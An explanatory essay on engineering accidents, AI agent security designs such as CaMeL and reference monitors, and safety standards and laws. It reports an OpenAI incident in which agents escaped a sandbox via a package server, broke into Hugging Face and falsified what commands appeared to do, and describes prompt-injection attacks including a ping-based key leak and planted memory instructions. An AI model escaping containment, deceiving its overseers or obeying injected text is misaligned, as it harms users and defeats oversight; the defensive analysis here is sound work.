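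Cloudflare's outage fits this description well. A change meant to improve a database's security stopped websites from loading, and an intermittent fault and an unrelated breakdown misled the engineers. Ariane was also tightly coupled, but its chain of causes was simple enough to write in five steps, and an ordinary ground test could have prevented the accident. CrowdStrike's tight coupling was a choice, and the company has since begun to release these files in stages, which gives it time to stop a bad one.

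Perrow's theory is hard to test because he gave no measure of complexity or coupling, so after an accident one can nearly always find enough of both to call the accident normal. The theory also includes no date by which an accident must happen, a weakness it shares with the untestable security claims that Herley described.

Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with Knight on independently written programs, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that investigators should not look mainly for broken parts, because accidents often arise from interactions between parts that each work as specified. She argues that safety depends on controls over the whole system's behaviour. For example, somebody must ensure that a rocket's two navigation units cannot both shut down in flight.

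The Ariane accident supports Leveson's argument almost perfectly. Lions writes that the units' supplier "was only following the specification given to it", which required the units to stop after any such error. The main computer acted on the data it received, and even the self-destruct system worked properly. The CrowdStrike accident fits less well because some parts were faulty. The program supplied 20 values where its own definition specified 21, and the company lists a "logic error" in the checker. Leveson's broader theory can still explain the accident as a lack of control over testing and release, but it can explain almost any accident this way, because an investigator can always name a control that would have helped.

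Both patterns occur in the OpenAI case. The agents broke into Hugging Face by exploiting software faults, but they built the first message board in May with a login that OpenAI had given them, so they did not need to exploit a vulnerability. In the Copilot case too, the mail system delivered a message and the search found it, as they should. It is unclear whether the model worked "as specified", because a learned model has no complete specification. Leveson's distinction between a faulty part and a bad interaction is therefore harder to apply to AI agents, although her advice to control the whole system may be even more useful for them.

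A group at Berkeley objected to Perrow's pessimism. From the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied American air traffic control, a nuclear power company and the navy's aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations, because all three did dangerous and complicated work for years with remarkably few disasters. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), La Porte and Paula Consolini attributed this record to practices such as constant training, overlapping checks, and letting the people closest to a problem take charge in an emergency. On an aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing.

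OpenAI's new rules similarly require staff who receive one of the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, an alert like the one on 27 June might have ended the test two weeks before the attack, if the system had classed it as serious enough.

But accidents alone cannot show that such habits work, because that requires a comparison with organisations that had no accidents. Good records may also have other explanations. Scott Sagan examined the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found close calls in which luck seemed to play a large part. Leveson and three colleagues argued in 2009 that the Berkeley group's examples were less complex or less tightly coupled than Perrow's, and used technology that changed slowly. This slow change makes the lesson difficult to apply to an AI company,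 which may replace its most important component every few months.

Perrow and the Berkeley group disagree less than they seem to, because a system can run safely for decades and still have an accident eventually. The evidence from these cases favours Leveson's view as a guide for investigators and the habits the Berkeley group described as a guide for managers. Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable remains unproven.

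### Old causes and a new one

| Case | Assumption that failed | Shared part | Why the damage was large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Horizontal speed stays within Ariane 4's range | The same software in both units | Steering depended entirely on their data |
| CrowdStrike | The program supplies 21 values | One data file for all customers' machines | The program ran inside the Windows kernel |
| Cloudflare | Only one database answers the query | One file for the whole network | The file could stop the program that carried the traffic |
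| OpenAI | The package server only supplies packages | One server for agents in separate sandboxes | The server could reach the internet |
| Copilot | Retrieved text is only information | One input for company files and strangers' email | The assistant could read whatever its user could |

Unchecked assumptions, shared parts and wide permissions appear in both groups of accidents. Rapid release was important only at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, which released updates quickly because a slow update leaves customers exposed to new attacks. OpenAI had far more time, since its staff first saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in.

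CrowdStrike's fault had no effect until somebody happened to write a description that triggered it. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, tried one route after another until they found a fault they could use, so the rarity of such faults in normal use was little protection. In Anderson and Needham's terms, the conventional systems failed in Murphy's world, where faults are triggered by chance, while OpenAI's sandbox had to withstand Satan, an opponent that looks for them. The agents did not have to be malicious to search for faults in this way. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

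Repairs are also less reliable against a component that searches for ways around them. Ariane's engineers removed a fault by protecting the number that had grown too large. OpenAI's engineers blocked the routes they had found on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July the agents were using others.

**Records** of what AI agents did are also less trustworthy. Lions' board recovered the navigation units from the wreckage and used the data in their memory to trace the failure. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had deliberately falsified what some of their commands appeared to do. The falsifications they found were small, obvious experiments, and they saw no successful attempt to alter the original logs afterwards, but they could not rule one out.

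All of this has some precedent. OpenAI recalls a program from a decade ago that learned to play a boat-racing game by hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Human employees also find ways round rules when their targets are impossible. The July incident was probably so severe in large part because it arose from a test that asked agents to hack with their safeguards off. But agents can attack systems without being asked to hack, as the one that attacked the package server on 8 May did while working on a spreadsheet.

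### What accident reports cannot measure

The factors that recur in accidents may be equally common in systems that never have one. If 95% of all software projects contain an unchecked assumption, about 95% of accidents will involve one even if such assumptions don't make accidents more likely. To measure the effect, investigators would have to inspect similar projects that did not fail, which they seldom have a reason to do.

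Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Lions notes that reviewers of a programme the size of Ariane successfully deal with thousands of potential problems, so missing one does not prove they were careless. To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, one would need to know how many similar alerts had been harmless.

Who investigates an accident affects what the report explains. CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and OpenAI investigated their own accidents, though CrowdStrike and OpenAI also brought in outsiders. CrowdStrike's analysis explains the missing value in detail, but its one-sentence finding on gradual release states only that the files should be released gradually, not why they weren't. Lions' board, which had members from outside the project, went further and criticised the programme's attitude to software.

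The outside researchers at OpenAI had six days on site. The company chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without an explicit note. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the agreed scope, so the claims about what those safeguards would have done are supported only by OpenAI's own statements. The researchers also had more material than they could read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the researchers caught them making mistakes.

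Nobody can calculate a failure rate from such reports alone, however many there are. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, but these were not independent trials, because the agents influenced one another. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour by agents at all the major AI companies. Nobody can tell whether dozens is a lot without knowing how many times those companies ran their agents. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. To calculate a rate, companies would also have to log the runs in which nothing went wrong.

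## System designs that assume the model will fail

OpenAI's sandbox was supposed to hold whatever the agents inside it did. Engineers have long designed systems this way, expecting that some part will fail or turn against its owner. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published several of the main rules in 1975. A bank could apply them to an assistant that answers customers' email:

- Least privilege: the assistant gets only the permissions its job requires, so one that explains fees cannot move money.
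- Isolation: it runs in its own compartment, and a fault there does not spread.
- Complete mediation: a checkpoint examines every request the assistant makes, and there is no way round it.
- A small trusted computing base: the checkpoint and everything it relies on are simple enough for people to examine closely.
- Layered defences: an attack that passes one protection meets another.
- Recovery: the bank keeps logs and backups, and holds large payments for a few hours so that staff can cancel them.

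Security engineers call the checkpoint a reference monitor. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1972 study for the US Air Force. The study required the monitor to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify.

### When a second layer helps

Suppose the bank puts two filters in front of its assistant, and each misses 1% of attacks. The share of attacks that both miss is 1% times the second filter's miss rate on the attacks that got past the first.

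| Attacks missed by the first filter that the second also misses | Attacks that pass both |
|---|---|
| 1%, as with any other attack (independent failures) | 0.01% |
| Half | 0.5% |
| All | 1% |

In the last row, the second filter adds nothing. If developers trained both filters on the same collection of attacks, the true share of attacks that get through is probably well above 0.01%, because the filters will tend to have the same gaps, much as Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes. Attackers also look for text that gets past both filters. Even if the filters failed independently, someone who sent 10,000 different attacks would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

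It is better to add a layer that works differently. If ordinary code refuses every payment above £100, the wording of an email makes no difference. The code may have faults, but text that fools the filters will not normally trigger them. This layer limits the loss from each successful attack, though it does not make such attacks rarer.

### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for applying these rules to an entire AI agent. An operating system checks each request a program makes for a file instead of trusting the program. Under the paper's proposal, the software around a language model would treat the model in the same way. The rules would then hold whether a forbidden action came from an attacker's text, a mistake or a bad goal the model learned in training. Developers could still train models to resist attacks, but security would not depend on that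 training succeeding.

To support this, the paper examines eleven attacks that researchers demonstrated on real AI products and finds an improper flow of information in all of them. Its summary table lists excessive privileges in six, and its text adds a seventh, which planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory and sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

A small gap in an approval step can be enough to leak a secret. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds. `ping` looks up that computer's name over the internet, so instructions hidden in a code file could get the agent to leak a secret key by putting it in the name.

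The analysis is a useful checklist but weak evidence that the principles would have worked. The researchers assigned the labels after the fact, and any data theft counts as an improper flow of information. They also apply the principles to the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents used the package server to get around OpenAI's block on internet connections, so mediation was not complete. The paper concludes that the implementation failed, not the approach. That is a fair reading of this case, although one could say the same after any escape.

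The main unsolved problem the paper identifies is how to turn a loose request into an exact policy. The developer of a phone app can list the permissions it needs once, because the app always does the same job, but an agent's job changes with each request. If a user asks it to "send Priya what she needs for the audit, but nothing sensitive", the reference monitor needs a list of permitted files, and the word "sensitive" doesn't determine which files belong on it. A second language model could write the list, but its mistakes would then become part of the policy. Nobody has yet built the translator the paper calls for, one with a known limit on how far its policies can depart from the request.

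Labeling data by its source raises another problem. When a model reads five sources and writes a paragraph, software cannot tell which source influenced which word, so the paragraph must carry all five labels. After a few such steps, every piece of data carries every label, and the labels no longer help to decide anything.

### CaMeL on one request

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, reduces the first problem by fixing the agent's actions before it reads anything a stranger could have written. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the agent between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains, a "privileged" model plans the task without ever seeing untrusted text, which is read by a "quarantined" model that has no tools.

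Suppose a user types: "Send Priya the document she asks for in her latest email." The plan might look like this:

```
email    = read_latest_email(sender="Priya")
title    = quarantined_model("Which document does she want?", email)
document = find_file(title)
address  = look_up_contact("Priya")
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

1. The privileged model writes this program from the user's request and a description of the available tools. It has not seen the email and never will.
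2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and attaches two labels, one for where the email came from and one for who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a title. The title inherits the email's labels, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted.
4. The interpreter finds the document, with a label listing its permitted readers. It takes Priya's address from the user's own contacts, which this example treats as a trusted source.
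5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or denies the action. Here the policy requires that the address come from a trusted source and that its owner be a permitted reader of the attachment.

Suppose an intruder has broken into Priya's mailbox and sent an email with a hidden instruction to forward the payroll to an outside address. The privileged model never receives the instruction, and the only line in the program that sends anything already contains Priya's address. The instruction may still cause the quarantined model to return "payroll" as the title. The interpreter would then fetch the payroll file, and the policy would block the email if Priya isn't allowed to read that file. Otherwise, the payroll would go to her mailbox, where the intruder could read it.

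CaMeL therefore guarantees that untrusted text cannot add an action to the plan, but not that the data in the plan's actions are correct. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of a transfer that follows the user's plan exactly but pays into an account chosen by the attacker. Such an attack needs no instruction, only a false account number, and a policy has to catch it.

Narisetty and colleagues list other gaps, most of which CaMeL's own designers acknowledge:

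- An injection can make a summary misleading. The summary is not an action, so no policy checks it.
- Information can leak through the way a program behaves, for example through whether it stops with an error. The designers demonstrated two such leaks.
- CaMeL trusts the user's own words, so a user who pastes in text from a malicious website carries the attack past the barrier.

Even a correct plan must use some untrusted data, so the meaning of "secure" is not obvious. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes comparing the real agent with an imaginary one that runs the same plan under the same checks, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. This separates the harm injection causes from the harm the plan would have allowed anyway.

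### What the protection costs

The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office software. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No injection of the kind CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. These drawbacks are small given that CaMeL guarantees protection against such injections, which no filter can do.

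The loss can be much larger. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on the same 97 tasks, without any attacks, using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed only 49. Many of the failures occurred because the model wrote plans that did not do what the user wanted, but in at least 17 cases the security rules blocked a harmless task.

AgentDojo also suits CaMeL unusually well, because an agent can plan most of its tasks from the start. To pay a bill, for example, the agent can decide at the start to read the file and then send the money. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require the agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 new tasks that all require this, often because a website gives a legitimate instruction such as "please log in first". The table gives the range of their results for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5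 Sonnet. Progent and DRIFT, two other systems that enforce rules outside the model, can both adjust those rules during a task.

| Protection | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52–60% | 12–38% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 7–25% | 0–2% |
| DRIFT | 30–37% | 1–3% |

CaMeL's perfect security score means little here, because an agent that did nothing would get the same score. Its usefulness score follows almost directly from how Li and colleagues chose the tasks. They also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, although CaMeL is supposed to handle some of these cases by asking. Vague requests don't fully explain the result, because *AutoDojo* (2026) classifies 18 of the 60 tasks as fully specified, and CaMeL failed those too.

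Li and colleagues suggest that training the model may be the more practical defence. In their tests, Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, completed 55% of the tasks, and 9% of attacks on it succeeded. But they used one standard, fixed attack, and Nasr and colleagues had already broken this defence with adaptive attacks.

### CaMeL's successors

CaMeLoT, one of several extensions of CaMeL from 2026, checks the whole plan before the first action. CaMeL's policies look at one action at a time, so they cannot easily express a rule such as "if you open an incident ticket, you must eventually close it or pass it on". CaMeLoT turns the plan into a small finite-state machine and has a model checker examine every path through it. If a path breaks a rule, the planner gets that path as a counterexample and tries again. In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans, CaMeLoT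 caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, although Nikolaou and colleagues, who developed CaMeLoT, had chosen rules whose violations CaMeL was likely to miss.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because the planner must prepare for screens it will never see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the planner write a plan with a branch for each likely situation. These plans averaged about 40 branches, versus about four on AgentDojo, and the protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still cannot add a branch, but can steer the agent into an existing one, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice, which the plan includes a step to dismiss.

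Joining protected agents can undo the protection. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The user asked the system to send a summary to a colleague. The coordinator put the summary, which contained an injected instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the coordinator as its user, so its planner read the request as trusted text and planned an extra email to an outsider.

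Sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels fixes this flaw. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with separate channels. The 0.2% rate suggests that the flaw seldom matters against standard attacks, but an attacker who knows about it would target it.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

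CaMeL tries to protect agents that can do many kinds of task. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that such general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They ask instead what useful agents people can build for limited jobs. They describe six designs guided by the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

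| Pattern | What the designer does | What the agent loses | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and hides the results from it | Any request the designer did not foresee | At most, set off an action on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | Has the model fix its actions before it reads outside data | The freedom to change course | Alter the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
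| Map-reduce | Gives each document to a separate model that may return only, say, yes or no | Tasks that do not divide this way | Get the attacker's own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | Keeps outside text away from the model that has tools | Planning that depends on what the text says | Corrupt the values taken from the text |
| Code-then-execute | Has the model write a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Steps that nobody could foresee | Corrupt the data the program handles |
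| Context minimisation | Deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Replies that depend on the user's exact wording | Influence the first step, such as a database search |

The recruiter whose model followed an instruction hidden in a CV could use map-reduce. A separate copy of the model would read each CV and return only a number from 1 to 10, and ordinary code would sort the numbers. A dishonest candidate could still use a hidden instruction to get a 10, but it could not change anyone else's score or make the model send an email. The recruiter would have to decide whether this is good enough, but would presumably meet the candidate before hiring him.

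Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect plan-then-execute to make an email and calendar assistant only slightly less useful, because outside text should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. This seems right for requests such as "tell my regular collaborators that I'll be away", but optimistic for the tasks that Li and colleagues wrote, in which the agent learns of a necessary step only by reading.

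### Wrong rules, tired users and flawed checkpoints

All these designs move trust from the model to something else, and critics can fairly ask whether the replacement deserves it.

Someone has to write the rules these systems enforce, which can take a lot of work. *AutoDojo* did not run CaMeL on Li and colleagues' tasks because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each set of tools. Progent has a language model write its rules, which saves labour but brings back a part that an attacker can try to fool. There is also pressure to loosen the rules. Garby and colleagues (2026) observe in *The LLMbda Calculus* that systems for tracking information often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and they say reviewers should look hardest at those exceptions.

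Still, a wrong rule is easier to fix than a wrong model. Once Claude Code's developers know about `ping`, they can require approval for it without making any other command less safe. Retraining a model to correct one mistake could make its other behavior less safe.

Systems often ask the user to decide doubtful cases. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. An assistant that asks for permission 20 times in a working day asks about 5,000 times a year, and if one of those requests comes from an attacker, the user has had thousands of chances to learn that clicking "yes" is harmless. Even an attentive user can miss an attack, because an attacker can hide data in characters that the screen does not show. Designers can keep confirmation useful by reserving it for a few serious actions, such as paying a new recipient.

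The checkpoint is software too, with the usual faults. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), which uses a programming language to confine agents, lists what its users must trust: the compiler, a library, the system that runs the code and, optionally, a second language model. Any of these could have flaws. But a function that compares an address with a list is far simpler than a language model, so engineers can test it thoroughly or even prove it correct, as they did for the entire seL4 kernel.

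There is little evidence yet about how such checkpoints stand up to determined attackers. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most published results come from fixed attacks, the kind of test that made filters look good until Nasr and colleagues broke them. They tried an adaptive attack on Progent themselves, using a small open model:

| | Unprotected | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
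|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User's tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, so it was probably a poor attack. It tried to make the malicious action look routine, which may have made the agent less likely to carry it out. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds this kind of protection, and they describe the results as preliminary. The test shows that Progent withstood one attempt but reduced the agent's useful work by about two-fifths.

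### When to leave the model out

The loss of usefulness is the most serious objection, because people buy general-purpose agents to handle situations that nobody planned for. No design described here removes this conflict between security and usefulness, but David C's advice for the UK's cyber security centre includes a simple rule that shows how severe it is in a given case. The rule, which comes from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model reads text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who writes to the bank cannot make payments from a customer's account, so an assistant that has just read the stranger's email should not be able to either.

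Under this rule the assistant can still sort the bank's mail, draft replies for staff to check and look up public information. It cannot read an invoice from an unknown sender and pay it. If the bank wants the assistant to do that, it has to accept that an attacker may control the payment, and work out what this would cost given its limits and delays. If it cannot tolerate that risk, it should consider leaving the language model out, as David C advises. A clerk could approve the invoices, or ordinary code could match them to purchase orders.

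## What standards and laws require in place of perfection

A bank that lets an AI assistant pay invoices from strangers has to decide how much risk to accept. Engineers who run chemical plants, railways and aircraft have made such decisions for decades, and none of the standards they have written for making them requires a system that cannot fail.

### Integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery safe, such as one that shuts down a boiler when the pressure gets too high. Engineers start with the harm and work backwards. Suppose the pressure would burst a boiler once in ten years without a shutdown system, and the operator can tolerate a burst once in 5,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail on at most one demand in 500. The standard sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels, or SILs, which Daniels and Tudor (2022) reproduce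 in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*:

| Level | Failures per demand, for systems that seldom act | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems that act often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
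| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The boiler needs SIL 2. Even the strictest level, SIL 4, allows for failures. If 1,000 devices run continuously and only just meet it, one of them will fail dangerously about every 11 years.

These rates apply to the whole safety function, including its sensors and valves. Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that the software inherits the level of the function it serves, but nobody has to demonstrate that it achieves the rate. The standard recommends development methods instead. Ladkin and Littlewood think makers should routinely demonstrate the rate, but they know of very few who have done so adequately. One reason is that it would take 300 million failure-free hours of testing to show even the highest failure rate allowed at SIL 4 with 95% confidence.

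The standard defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs "the specified safety functions". For the boiler, engineers can specify the function as a pressure and a valve position. For a learned model that must stop a robot when somebody is in the way, they cannot specify "somebody" in pixels, just as they could not specify a stop sign. They can still estimate a failure rate by having people mark the model's answers, but the estimate depends on which pictures the engineers chose.

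### Reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable

In Britain, an operator that has met a numerical target must still reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle that engineers call ALARP. It goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when an unsupported underground road collapsed. The court held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

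Suppose a guard on a machine would remove a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a death, and the company values preventing a death at £2 million. The guard is then worth £200 a year. If it cost £300 a year, the company would have to fit it, because £300 is not grossly more than £200. If it cost £20,000 a year, the company could probably refuse.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested upper and lower limits for this weighing in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A yearly risk of death would be intolerable in most cases if it were above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, and broadly acceptable if it were below 1 in a million.

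ALARP (reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable") suits learned models better than integrity levels do in one respect, because it doesn't require a complete specification. A bank can compare the cost of a payment limit with the loss the limit would prevent. But that comparison depends on the probability of the loss, which nobody can estimate reliably when the danger comes from an attacker.

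### Why aviation judges the process

Aviation regulators judge software largely by how its makers built it. Their main standard, DO-178C, has five levels, based on the worst outcome a software failure could contribute to. At level A, where the aircraft could be lost, developers must meet 71 objectives, such as tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and showing that their tests exercise the code thoroughly. At level D, they must meet only 26. The standard states that reaching a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate".

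Daniels and Tudor defend this refusal with the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs without failure for 35,040 hours and then fails on 29 February 2020. This is a good argument against trusting a bare count of hours, but a weaker one against Ladkin and Littlewood, who also reject such a count unless future conditions match past ones exactly.

Nobody can say how many failures the 71 objectives prevent, which is the weakness of judging the process. The European regulator, EASA, seems to share this doubt, since Daniels and Tudor report that it will not accept a good development process as the only protection against a total loss of flight controls. EASA has promoted independently written versions of the same software as an extra safeguard, although Knight and Leveson's students showed that separate teams can make the same mistakes.

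The process also depends on a specification even more than a failure rate does. Developers cannot trace a requirement such as "recognise a runway" to particular weights in a neural network. Testing every line of the network's code is also of little use, because a typical network runs the same lines for every picture.

### Known flaws: the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Its general rule is that products must have "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", as quoted in cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*. If the maker's risk assessment shows that the requirement applies, a product must also reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". This turns the second of the bank's three claims, that nobody knows of a fault,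 into a legal duty. After the sale, the maker must deal with new vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years.

The maker must also report two kinds of event, vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting and severe security incidents. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), the deadlines run from the moment the maker becomes aware of the event:

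| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the fuller notification |

A zero-day that nobody has exploited does not trigger this duty, as Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) explains. That is sensible, because a central list of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers. The exemption also means regulators will not learn from these reports how many flaws makers find before criminals do.

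Only the reporting duties of the EU Cyber Resilience Act are in force in December 2026. They have applied since 11 September, including to older products. The other requirements take effect on 11 December 2027, and Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* (2026) notes that products already on the market by then will be exempt from them unless someone substantially modifies the products. A company that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect* (2026). The Act generally doesn't cover standalone cloud services, so it may not apply to a chatbot that people use only through a website.

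The phrase "known exploitable vulnerability" fits ordinary software well, because a flaw such as a buffer overflow is either in the code or not, and a patch removes it. An email assistant built on a language model is open to prompt injection, a well-known weakness that cannot be patched away. Read literally, the rule would keep such an assistant off the market. Regulators will more likely let the maker use its risk assessment to argue that limits on the assistant's permissions make the weakness tolerable, but no court has ruled on this yet.

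### An appropriate level: Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include models that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Makers must state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. They must make the systems as resilient as possible to errors and, where appropriate, take measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples. Article 9 also requires that makers judge the residual risk to be acceptable.

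These duties are not binding yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as the recruiter's, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 15 allows for imperfection, but it gives no number for an "appropriate" level of accuracy or robustness. Measuring accuracy also requires knowing the right answers. The recruiter could state that the model agrees with experienced staff on 90% of CVs, but this measures how well it imitates the staff, whose judgment may be poor. Measured robustness depends on which attacks the maker tried. Technical standards may eventually fill these gaps, and they will need to specify who attacks the system and for how long.

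### What the public may expect: the Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive (2024) makes companies pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies place on the market after that date.

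A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the product may change as it continues to learn and whether it meets safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. A maker remains liable for defects that arise later from its own updates or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the product was defective, provided the victim shows that a defect is likely.

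This law depends least on a specification from the maker, since a judge can decide after an accident that a car should have recognised the stop sign. But the maker gets little guidance in advance. The maker has a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict it. Lawyers will probably argue about whether this defence covers a model's strange error on one particular picture when the general weakness has been publicly known for years.

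The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and loss of data that people don't use for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the victims of the card fraud would have had to rely on other laws.

### Safety cases

Standards and laws can also require a maker to explain, before a system goes into use, why it is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Offshore oil platforms in Britain have needed one since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, which killed 167 people.

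The bank could make this case for an assistant that pays invoices:

1. Claim: the assistant cannot lose more than £2,000 before staff notice.
2. Every payment goes through one checkpoint. The evidence is a review of the network and a failed attempt by hired attackers to get round it.
3. The checkpoint refuses any payment above £100 and any after the twentieth in a day. The evidence is a machine-checked proof.
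4. Staff compare each day's payments with purchase orders before the next day's begin. The evidence is a series of drills with false invoices.

The argument does not depend on how the model behaves, so the bank needs no specification of that behaviour. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe: that it is unable to cause one, that other measures control it well enough, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that people can rely on the judgment of other AI systems that have earned their trust. The first two resemble the bank's argument, while the last two depend on what a model has learned, which is much harder to establish.

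After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. The paper says that structured safety documentation should be required before any reinforcement-learning run of a frontier model (one of the most capable) continues. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

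The documents would cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how the sandbox contains the model, and how monitors watch it. A second employee would look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account of the plan. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and each could veto the run. If nobody responded to a priority alert in time, training would pause automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) notes that the guidelines do not cover the use of a model after training, inside or outside the company.

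By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The process includes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and before it moves from internal use to the public. OpenAI sets these rules itself and can change them.

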